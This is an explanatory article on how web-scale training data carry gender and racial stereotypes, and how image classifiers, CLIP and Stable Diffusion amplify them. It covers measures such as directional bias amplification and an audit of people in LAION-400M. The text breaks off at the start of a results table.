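# How stereotypes in web-scale training data are amplified by large AI models and carried between text, images and recommendations

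## Web corpora, foundation models and what counts as amplification

Large AI models learn from text and pictures that people have put on the web, and this material links social groups to traits, jobs and status. A stereotype is a general belief that makes such a link, for instance that nurses are women. In data, it can be measured by whether a group and a concept appear together more often than the group's overall share predicts. If women are 40% of the people in a collection of photographs but 85% of the people whose captions mention nursing, the collection carries the stereotype, even if the photographers didn't believe it.

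A model that learns from such a collection may copy the skew, enlarge it, shrink it or reverse it. Researchers call the enlargement bias amplification. Because amplification is relative, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same set of generated pictures depending on what they compare it with. To assess those conclusions, a reader needs to know roughly how the data are assembled and what the models do with them.

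### Web text and language models

Developers first train a foundation model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text or captioned images, mostly from the web. People then use the model directly or adapt it to many tasks. Many developers publish a model without its corpus, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of their language models, along with the counts at each stage of filtering.

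The team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or internal repetition. That left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of these were exact copies of other pages, and removing both exact and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team raised the share of science and software pages well above its natural level and repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of the rest is academic documents and code.

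Each of these steps can change how often a group appears alongside a concept, even though none of them checks how a page portrays women or immigrants. Deduplication, for example, gives a sexist joke on a thousand sites the same weight as a joke on one site, and a preference for science pages changes which occupations appear. The web and the training data are therefore different baselines, and the model has learned only from the training data.

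Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters to give the tokens that actually came next as much probability as possible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains why this is maximum-likelihood estimation, which pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus. If "he" follows a certain kind of sentence about engineers three times as often as "she", a well-fitted model will give "he" about three times the probability. The training objective alone should therefore lead the model to roughly reproduce the corpus's frequencies. The fit is never exact, though, because the model makes similar predictions in similar contexts. This lets it handle sentences that nobody has written before, but it may also carry an association from a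 common occupation over to a rare one.

A rule then turns the probabilities into text, and the choice of rule affects how often each word appears. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 75% and "she" 25%. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it produces "she" a quarter of the time, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token and so never produces "she". Aboulalaâ argues more generally that if a continuation is right in 45% of contexts, writing it every time over-represents it.

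A setting called temperature, written T, allows for choices between these two. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. With T = 1 nothing changes. With T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so a 75 to 25 split becomes 90 to 10. Many systems also keep only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold, often 90% or 95%. A pronoun with a 4% chance is then never chosen if the other pronoun holds the remaining 96%. Both a temperature below 1 and this cutoff make the output more skewed than the model's probabilities, without changing what the model has learned.

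Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant through fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each of these stages can shift the probabilities again, in either direction.

### Captioned pictures, CLIP and image generators

The counterpart of a web page in an image corpus is an image with its alt-text, a short description in the page's code that appears if the image cannot load. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million image-text pairs to train CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept the most common subjects from dominating the dataset.

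CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. In training, the networks process a batch of N image-text pairs together, which gives N × N possible combinations, of which only N are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs, measured as the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The trained model can label a new photograph by comparing it with candidate labels, entered as text, and choosing the closest. Stereotypes in the captions can affect how close an image is to a label. If photographs of women often come with the word "nurse", the training may place a woman in scrubs closer to "nurse" than to "doctor".

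OpenAI did not release the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Most replications therefore use the open LAION collections, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took images with alt-text from Common Crawl and dropped duplicates, texts under five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. They then used CLIP to score the similarity between image and text in each remaining pair and discarded pairs scoring below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a larger dataset built the same way, with thresholds of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages.

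This last filter removed about 90% of the data, leaving about 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025). *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) puts the number of candidate pairs for LAION-5B at 50 billion. The training data for newer models therefore depends on CLIP, an older model whose own training data is private. If CLIP gives lower scores to accurate captions about some group, that group makes up a smaller share of the corpus before any new training starts.

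Even an open collection can change slightly over time. LAION distributes links to images rather than the images themselves, and some links stop working. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy from September 2022 that contained 90.7% of the original image-text pairs to label the people in the collection.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also learn from captioned pictures. During training, developers add random noise to each picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, using the prompt as an input throughout. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed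 version of the image to save computation. Users can also set a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the process pushes the picture towards the prompt.

A text encoder, in many systems CLIP's, converts the prompt into numbers for the network. A stereotype can therefore enter the picture in two ways. The generator can learn it from the captioned images, or the encoder's representation of the word "engineer" can already contain it. The second is a case of cross-modal propagation, the passage of a stereotype from one medium to another. Since each starting noise yields a different picture, a single image of a male engineer is weak evidence of either, so researchers have to generate many pictures from one prompt and count how many show men.

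### Harms, and fairness tests that need a right answer

A skewed count can lead to two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or leaves it out. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites an image search for "doctor" that returned more men than women. Allocative harm comes from who gets a job, a loan or a service, as when a screening program rejects qualified women.

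The relationship between representational and allocative harms is less settled. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often upstream of allocative ones and as damaging in their own right. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls allocative bias a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a credit model can reject one group's loan applications more often on the basis of income and postcode without portraying anybody.

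The best-known fairness tests grew up around allocation. Take an invented hiring program that screens 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| All selected | 52% | 38% |

Demographic parity requires the program to select both groups at the same rate. The program doesn't meet this requirement, since it selects 52% of one group and 38% of the other. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds as an alternative. Under equalised odds, qualified people must be selected at the same rate in both groups, and so must unqualified people. The program satisfies equalised odds because it selects 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in each group.

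Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a program can satisfy it by selecting unqualified people. The program in this example would reach parity by adding 14 unqualified women, which would raise the selection rate among unqualified women from 10% to 33% and help no qualified woman. Second, parity rules out a perfectly accurate program whenever the groups differ in the true outcome, as they do in the table, whereas equalised odds permits one. Neither criterion accounts for why 60 of the men and only 40 of the women count as qualified, so a program could satisfy equalised odds while reproducing a biased standard of qualification.

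Equalised odds also requires knowing whether each applicant really was qualified. A program that labels photographs can meet this requirement, because a person in a photograph is either cooking or not. But the prompt "a photo of an engineer" has no correct gender to condition on. Demographic parity does not transfer directly either, since the prompt belongs to no group and gender appears only in the output. The remaining option is to compare the share of each gender in the output with some other set of shares.

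### Four baselines

Suppose an image generator draws 20% of its engineers as women. All the figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Women among engineers | The model's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25% | amplifies the skew towards men |
| Workforce | 15% | dampens it |
| People's answers to the same prompt | 20% | matches it |
| Equal shares | 50% | under-represents women |

A critic who says this model makes the stereotype worse and a developer who says its pictures are more balanced than the profession could both be right.

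Comparing a model's output with its training images isolates what the model has added, so "amplification" without qualification means amplification relative to the training data. This comparison requires access to those data and a decision about whether to count only images whose captions contain the word "engineer" or all images that show one. A related quantity, bias transfer, is the degree to which skews in the data predict skews in the model, whatever their size. Transfer can be strong without amplification. For example, if a model halved every skew in its training data, the data would still predict the model's skews perfectly.

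Comparing a model's pictures with workforce statistics shows whether they would mislead someone about the world. These statistics vary by country and year and partly reflect past exclusion, so matching them does not make the output fair. Comparing the model's output with people's answers to the same prompt shows whether the model is more stereotyped than the humans it might replace, though the result depends heavily on who is asked. A baseline of equal shares requires no data and expresses a view of what the output ought to be. Because this baseline contains no skew, "under-represents" describes a shortfall from it better than "amplifies" does.

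Random variation limits what all four comparisons can show. With 100 pictures, a true share of 20% can produce counts from about 12 to 28, so a gap between 20% and 25% is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 percentage points either way, and the same gap is hard to dismiss as chance.

### Who counts as a woman in the picture

Counting people by group requires someone to assign each person to a group, usually from appearance alone. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, point out that the people in a dataset rarely supplied these labels themselves. The labels are proxies based on an annotator's perception and may not match a person's identity, so "perceived gender" and "perceived race" are more accurate terms. Studies have also mostly treated gender as binary, which leaves out non-binary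 people, and race as a short list of separate categories.

Perceived gender is the more consistent label of the two. Girrbach and colleagues compared their automatic labels with those of two human annotators on 648 images and found no case in which one was "male" and the other "female". The disagreements arose where the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed" and the classifier picked a gender, sometimes from clothing when most of the person was hidden. This could distort measurements of stereotypes in pictures of work. If a classifier treated a hard hat as a sign that the wearer was a man, part of the measured link between men and jobs that require hard hats would come from the classifier rather than the images.

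The two annotators agreed only moderately on race and ethnicity, which had seven categories. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.654, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the annotators and the classifier was almost the same, at 0.638. A better classifier would not help much, because people themselves disagree, especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Small differences between those groups are therefore not very reliable.

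The treatment of unclear cases can also affect whether a study finds amplification. Suppose 100 pictures of engineers show 20 women, 60 men and 20 people whose gender is unclear. Women are 20% of all the pictures, which is less than their 25% share of the invented training images, but they are 25% of the pictures with a gender label, which matches that share.

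## Labelling photographs: the first measurements of amplification

Researchers first measured bias amplification in programs that label photographs, several years before text-to-image models became widely available. Labelling suited the purpose because the training data were public and every photograph came with a correct label. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the comparison that many later studies adapt or correct.

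### The cooking pictures

Zhao and colleagues worked with imSitu, a collection of about 125,000 web photographs labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and the roles in it, such as the agent (the person doing it) and the tool. They kept the 212 activities that people perform, which left about 60,000 photographs, and trained a model to predict these labels for new photographs. VGG, an image network from 2014, turned each photograph into numerical features. A conditional random field, which scores labels in combination, then output the set of labels with the highest total. Because the model has a score for "cooking, with a woman as agent", a frying pan in the photograph can make it more likely to label the cook a woman.

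For each activity, a gender's share is the number of agents of that gender divided by the total number of male and female agents. If one gender has more than half of an activity in the training data, the activity's amplification is that gender's share in the model's labels for new photographs minus its share in the training data. The mean amplification is the average over all activities.

In the training data, 33% of the people cooking were men and 67% were women. In the model's labels, 16% were men and 84% were women, so the gap between the genders doubled from 34 percentage points to 68.

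This example, which later papers often repeat, is far from typical. The mean amplification on the images used for development was 5 percentage points, and only 46% of activities showed any. Amplification was worst for activities that were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points where one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. The model labelled every agent of "tuning" a man, compared with 88% in the training data. The team found a similar average amplification when they measured the link between gender and 66 kinds of object in COCO, another photograph collection.

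Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that changed how the trained model chose its labels, without retraining it. They required men's share of each activity, counted over all the new photographs, to stay within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. They called this a corpus-level constraint because it applies to the whole set of photographs rather than to each one. The program labels every photograph as usual and counts the results. If too few men are labelled as cooking, it shifts the scores slightly against "woman cooking" and labels everything again, for up to 100 rounds. The labels that change are those where the two genders had nearly equal scores.

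| Test images | Mean amplification before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu (activities) | 0.042 | 0.025 | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO (objects) | 0.040 | 0.021 | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The constraints reduced average amplification by 40% to 48% with almost no loss of accuracy. The effect was smaller for cooking, where men's share rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of 33%. The method also needs a large batch of new photographs and assumes that the batch has the same gender ratios as the training data.

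### Two directions of prediction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions released by Zhao and colleagues and found that the 2017 measure did not distinguish between two kinds of error. For example, men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the model's labels. The model might have been adding keyboard labels because the person was a man, or labelling people as men because there was a keyboard.

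The true labels show that the amplification came from the model's gender labels, not its object labels. The model reported keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, fewer than the 0.32% that contained one. But it labelled 78% of the people beside real keyboards as men, when 70% were. A program that doesn't need to report gender can therefore eliminate this kind of error by not reporting it.

The measure also ignored unequal group sizes. Men are about 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The 2017 measure still counted ovens as biased towards men, because men were more than half of the people pictured with them. When the model labelled even fewer of these people as men, it strengthened the association between women and ovens, but the measure recorded a 10-point drop in bias.

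Wang and Russakovsky replaced it with a pair of numbers. One covers the effect of a person's group, A, on the predicted task, T, where a task is anything the model has to label, such as an activity. The other covers the effect of the task on the predicted group. Both use the same formula:

BiasAmp = 1 / (number of groups × number of tasks) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a group and a task. The terms are:

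- Δ is the change that the model makes. In the direction A→T, it is the share of a group's pictures that the model labels with the task, minus the share that truly show it. In the direction T→A, it is the share of the task's pictures in which the model reports the group, minus the true share.
- y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often in the training data than their separate frequencies predict, and 0 otherwise.
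- The second half of the bracket reverses the sign of Δ when y is 0. If a group is already under-represented in a task, a further fall counts as amplification.

The counts of people in the next table come from an example by Wang and Russakovsky. The activity and the model's labels are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pictures | 90 | 30 |
| Truly painting | 30 (33.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |
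| Labelled as painting by the model | 18 (20%) | 24 (80%) |
| Δ | −13.3 points | +13.3 points |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the sum | +13.3 points | +13.3 points |

Women who paint are 20 of the 120 people, or 16.7%. Women are 25% of everyone and painters are 41.7%, so chance alone would give 10.4%. The true figure is higher, so y is 1 for women. Men who paint are 25% of everyone, and chance would give 31.3%, so y is 0 for men. The average of the two contributions gives an A→T amplification of 13.3 points, or 0.133.

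The 2017 measure gives the opposite result on the same labels. Men are 30 of the 50 true painters, so it tracks men's share of the painters, which drops from 60% to 43% (18 of the 42 predicted painters). The result is −17 points, which makes it look as though the model had reduced the bias.

T→A amplification depends on the model's gender labels. It would be zero if the model got everyone's gender right. If the model labelled 25 of the 50 true painters as women, when only 20 are, women's share would rise from 40% to 50% and the T→A amplification would be 0.10.

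Wang and Russakovsky then tested whether the two numbers respond to different causes. They trained a network on COCO and masked out the people in the pictures. T→A amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the network had little except the objects left to judge gender by. A→T amplification fell slightly below zero. The 2017 measure also rose, but it did not show which labels had become more biased.

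They also found a much simpler remedy than the corpus-level constraints. The 2017 model had labelled 75.6% of the COCO images as showing men, but the true figure was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold for "man" until the overall rate was right cut the mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the constraints had cut it only to 0.021. Much of the amplification measured on COCO therefore seems to have arisen because the model predicted "man" too often overall. However, 0.001 is an average under the old measure, which lets increases for some objects cancel decreases for others, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

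### Cancelling errors, balanced data and the choice of baseline

The directional measure can suffer from the same cancellation. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) showed how severe it can be by adding white corner pixels to pictures of handwritten digits and linking them to two arbitrary groups. In one trained model, the skew grew by 0.61 for one pixel and shrank by 0.60 for another, so the 2017 average was near zero. The paper also showed that combinations of labels can have their own skews. In imSitu, unloading and being indoors are each skewed towards men, but unloading indoors is skewed towards women, who are often handling laundry or dishes. The paper's own measure includes such combinations and averages the absolute changes. This prevents cancellation but hides whether a model amplified or dampened a skew.

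The directional measure can miss amplification when the data are balanced. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, selected 6,156 COCO images in which each of 12 objects appeared with equal numbers of men and women. As they masked more of each person, the network's gender labels depended more on the background, including skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 objects, but the directional measure stayed at exactly zero. With equal numbers, y is 0 for both genders, and any gain in one gender's share is a loss in the other's, so the two terms cancel.

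Tokas and colleagues instead trained a small second model to predict gender from the objects, once using the true gender labels and once using the network's. If the network's labels are easier to predict, the network has tied gender more closely to objects. This measure rose from 0.02 to 0.10 as the masks grew. Tokas and colleagues still prefer the directional measure for data such as hiring records, where fairness concerns equal rates rather than equal counts. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) adapts that measure to the automated scoring of English learners' work, and other researchers have developed amplification measures for image captions.

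All these measures assume that the true labels are known and worth matching. To show what happens when they are not, Wang and Russakovsky had the language model FitBERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared the same output with three baselines. T→A amplification was 0.137 against equal use of "he" and "she", and 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031, against English Wikipedia, which was part of the training text. It was −0.125 against American labour statistics, and this negative value would mean that the model dampened the skew.

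### Why the most accurate answer amplifies

Suppose 60% of the nurses in a training set are women, and a new picture shows a nurse in a mask and gown with no visible clue to gender. A program that must give one answer will be right most often if it answers "woman". Given 100 such pictures, it will answer "woman" every time and be right about 60 times, so 60% in the data becomes 100% in the output. The program's estimate of the share of women is correct, and the amplification comes entirely from turning that estimate into a single answer for each picture.

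A program that samples from its estimate would answer "woman" 60 times and "man" 40 times. This matches the proportions in the training data, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Greedy decoding and sampling differ in the same way in a language model. An image generator also samples, so always choosing the most likely answer cannot by itself explain the amplification that researchers have reported in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

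Most photographs do contain clues, and the amplification depends on how many do not. If half of the nurses are easy to classify and half are impossible to classify, the program labels 60% of the first half and all of the second half as women, which makes 80% overall. By the same arithmetic, about half of the cooking pictures in imSitu would have to be impossible to classify to raise women's share from 67% to 84%. That seems high for photographs of people, even with a 2014 network. The model may also have labelled some of the men who were cooking as doing something else.

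In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of model on imSitu and measured its amplification both from its top answers and from the probabilities behind them. Amplification was 0.097 in the top answers and 0.032 in the probabilities, so about two thirds of it came from choosing a single answer. Sampling answers from the probabilities would have avoided that part.

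The remaining third was already in the model's probability estimates. When Jia and colleagues corrected these probabilities so that their amplification almost vanished, amplification in the top answers was still 0.067, which fits this division. They suspected that overfitting had skewed the probabilities, because these moved closer to 0 and 1 as the model overfitted, but they did not establish the cause.

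Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a general version of the nurse example. They considered a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that makes the fewest errors possible given the information it has. In their setting there are two classes, and the larger one has share p. Each class's features follow a bell curve, with the same spread in both classes, and D is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. The classifier predicts the larger class more often than it occurs, by the amount

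B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two terms containing Φ add up to the share of cases that the classifier assigns to the smaller class. Subtracting them from 1 gives the share it assigns to the larger class, and subtracting p leaves the excess. With p = 0.6, the formula gives the following results for the nurses:

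| Distance D between the classes | Share labelled "woman" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0 (no clue) | 100% |

If the two classes are equally common, B is zero whenever the distance is above zero. Otherwise amplification grows as the features become less informative, and any attempt to remove it makes the classifier less accurate. Leino and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in four real datasets whose features came close to their assumptions. In a dataset on drug consumption, where the larger class made up 78% of the data and the features were weak, the classifier over-predicted that class by 12 percentage points. In a dataset on breast cancer, where the larger class made up 63% and the features were much better, it over-predicted that class by 2 points. These classes are outcomes rather than social groups, so the results support the mechanism but don't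 measure stereotypes.

They also identified a kind of amplification that developers can remove without losing accuracy. When many weak features point towards one class and training examples are scarce, the usual training method gives those features too much weight, which pushes predictions towards that class even when the classes are equally common. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network trained to predict the label "attractive" over-predicted it by 7.7 points. Removing weak features from the network's last layer reduced the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%.

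### Model size, training data and training time

Developers can do little about clues missing from a photograph, but they choose a model's size and how to train it. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used artificial groups to test how these choices affect amplification. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, and sorted the categories at random into two classes. They then inverted some of the pictures, so that inverted and normal pictures formed the two groups. They set the skew exactly by choosing how many more pictures to invert in one class than in the other. They measured A→T amplification, the effect of inversion on the predicted class, and averaged most results over 20 trained networks.

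Amplification was absent when the data had no skew and generally grew with the skew, until the data were so one-sided that little room remained. The other results were less regular:

- **Capacity.** Both small and large networks amplified more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network falls back on the easiest clue, the inversion, while a large one has room to use the inversion as well as the content.
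- **Accuracy.** Deeper and wider networks were steadily more accurate, including those that amplified more. The strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that gave the best accuracy was also weaker than the one that gave the least amplification.
- **Confidence.** Among larger networks, amplification rose along with overconfidence, meaning that the networks were right less often than their stated probabilities implied. Among small networks the relation ran the other way.
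- **Amount of data.** Amplification was highest with a medium-sized training set. With very few examples, the networks probably failed to learn the skew at all.
- **Training time.** Amplification was strongest early in training, fell as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end.

The peak comes early because networks can recognise an inverted picture almost perfectly, so they use inversion before they learn to tell the objects apart. When the researchers instead had the network predict inversion and used the objects to define the groups, the network dampened the skew early in training.

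Hall and colleagues also blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to see than the class. This is the reverse of the nurse example, as the network uses a visible group to guess an unclear activity. If gender is easier to recognise than what a person is doing, as it may be in many photographs, amplification should occur there too. However, they did not test this on pictures of people, and all their tasks had only two classes and two groups.

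*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies model size and regularisation mathematically, but with a different baseline. It defines bias as the gap in test error between two groups. It then divides the gap for one model trained on both groups by the gap between two models trained on one group each. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.15, and the joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.20 on the same groups, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.10 and the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means amplification compared with separate training, which can occur without any change in how often the model links a group to an activity.

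Their theory covers ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalizes large weights. To imitate neural networks of different sizes, they passed the features through a random transformation with an adjustable number of parameters. They derived formulas for each group's error when the dataset is very large, and solved them numerically. The solutions closely matched simulated data.

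Subramonian and colleagues found that an overparameterised model, one with more parameters than training examples, can amplify the gap even if the two groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading link between group and outcome. When the features outnumbered the examples, amplification peaked where the number of parameters equalled the number of examples. Adding more parameters then reduced amplification, but it levelled off above 1. The effect was greatest when there were about as many features as examples.

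A strong penalty on large weights kept the ratio close to 1. As the penalty weakened, amplification grew in overparameterised models, while models with fewer parameters than examples ended up with a smaller gap than separate training would produce. In this setting longer training acts much like a weaker penalty, so it should increase amplification in an overparameterised model. Hall and colleagues found that amplification fell for most of training, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they measured how often a network predicts a class for each group rather than differences in error.

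The closest thing to a practical test of the theory used pictures of handwritten digits, coloured red or green at random. Subramonian and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, then trained image networks on them. When they trained a separate network on each colour, the two had very different error rates, because more of the green labels were wrong. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, so joint training reduced the gap here, as the theory had predicted.

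## From LAION-400M to CLIP and Stable Diffusion: how much bias the data predict

Web-scale image collections lack the labels that came with imSitu and COCO, so researchers who found a skew in CLIP or Stable Diffusion usually had to compare it with workforce statistics or a small part of the training data. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M's pictures, then tested how well these labels predict which words a model links to women and which to men.

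### Labelling 200 million people

The team used an object detector, YOLO11, to draw boxes around people in the 376 million pictures they had managed to download. They set its confidence threshold low because they cared more about finding everyone than about avoiding false alarms. When an annotator checked 200 pictures, the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. It performed about equally well for men and women and for different skin tones. The team then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million of the original 276.8 million boxes, spread across 107.5 million pictures.

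To label gender, the researchers used large vision-language models (language models that also take pictures as input) to create training examples for a smaller classifier. Three of these models, InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6, labelled each of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". All three gave the same label for about 73% of the boxes. The researchers took 25,000 boxes per label, nearly all of them unanimous, and trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to reproduce the labels. They then used this classifier to label all 200 million boxes.

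The classifier was right on 97.2% of the held-out test boxes. This figure overstates its accuracy, because the test boxes came from the same pool as the training boxes, and that pool excluded most of the boxes on which the three models had disagreed. On two other collections, labelled by people, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to mistakes in that collection's labels.

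Labeling race took an extra step. For each of seven categories, the team searched the captions for country names and related terms and sampled a million boxes from the matching pictures. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. That left 33.5% of the boxes from the search for Black people but only 2.7% from the search for Latinos. A classifier trained on the remaining boxes matched 87% of the held-out labels. The race labels are still less reliable than the gender labels, because people often disagree about someone's race.

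The caption search may also have introduced bias. The classifier learned what "Middle Eastern" looks like from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria. If many of those were war photographs, it may have learned to treat a uniform or a rifle as a sign of ethnicity, which would exaggerate the group's link to violence in the audit.

### Crime words, sentiment and topics

Men make up 42% of the boxes and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear, so women are about 45% of the people with a definite gender label. White people are heavily over-represented, probably by more than the labels show, because the classifier labelled them "unclear" more often than it did others. Captions mention China more than any other country, but only 24% of those pictures show a person. The United States has the most pictures with people, while countries in Africa, South America and Southeast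 Asia have few relative to their populations.

To look for harmful associations, the team searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, including "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of the pictures whose captions contained these words with its share of the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share where the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
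| Black people | +51% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| White people | −22% |

These are relative changes. A 57% rise would take a share of 42% to about 66%. The 206% rise roughly triples the share of Middle Eastern people, which was small to begin with.

A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a police officer, a lawyer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal, and some of the words, such as "battery" and "poaching", also have innocent meanings. This ambiguity matters for measuring how the web portrays a group, but it matters less for what CLIP learns. CLIP's training moves a picture closer to the word "terrorist" if its caption contains that word, whether the person shown carried out an attack or survived one.

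The captions also differed in tone, which the team scored with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words. Excluding neutral captions, 21% of captions for pictures of women were negative, compared with 33% for pictures of men. For Middle Eastern people the figure was 40%, the highest of any racial group. A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the difference between men and women. However, a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions of women, many of them sexual. Its developers trained it specifically to find hatred of women and immigrants, so it may simply be better at finding that kind. Even so, the captions of women include a good deal of abuse despite their friendlier average tone.

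For a broader view of how the collection portrays each group, the team had a larger version of InternVL3 write a description of each person. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into a few recurring features, to match the descriptions to 2,392 topics. They measured the link between a group i and a topic t by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

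This is zero when the group and the topic occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often. Some of the strongest links were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault | poverty and hunger, skin conditions |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, the military | Islam, archaeology |
| Southeast Asian | martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets |
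| White | men's health, ageing, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Girrbach and colleagues read the general topics in the last row, such as ageing and pregnancy, as a sign that the collection treats White people as the default. That is plausible, but the method has some obvious noise. The strongest topic for Southeast Asian men was the programming language Java, because the descriptions mention the island of Java. "Volcanic eruption" scored highly for Black women, and the team could not explain why. Regional topics such as Islam and Bollywood also result partly from how the race classifier was trained, since it used pictures with country names in their captions.

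### From counts to model scores

The transfer test measures whether a trained model links to women the same words that appear mostly with women in the data. Girrbach and colleagues took words from two lists. One contained 3,488 social categories from a study of image search, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The other, So-B-IT, contained 405 words for testing bias, including many adjectives. After dropping words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions, they had 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second.

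Skew in the data is measured for each word, using the pictures that have the word in the caption and show either only women or only men. The measure is the share of these pictures that show women. If "sailor" had 1,000 such pictures and 250 showed women, the share would be 25%.

CLIP produces similarities rather than pictures, so its skew needed a different measure. The team compared each word c with a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men:

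d(c) = (mean similarity of c to the women − mean similarity of c to the men) / standard deviation of c's similarity to all the pictures

If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.22 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then d is 0.5. The positive sign means that CLIP places the word closer to women. The team repeated the measurement with pictures from LAION-400M, from Phase, a collection of labelled photographs, and from CausalFaces, a set of artificial faces.

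The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with "A picture of a sailor" and equivalent prompts for other words. They collected up to 100 pictures per word, each with exactly one person whose gender InternVL3 could label, and stopped after 500 attempts if they had not found enough. They measured the model's skew by the share of these pictures that showed women.

They then fitted a straight line to predict the model's skew from the data's. R² is the share of the variation between words that the line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The CLIP figures below are for the image-search list.

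| Model and test pictures | Correlation | R² |
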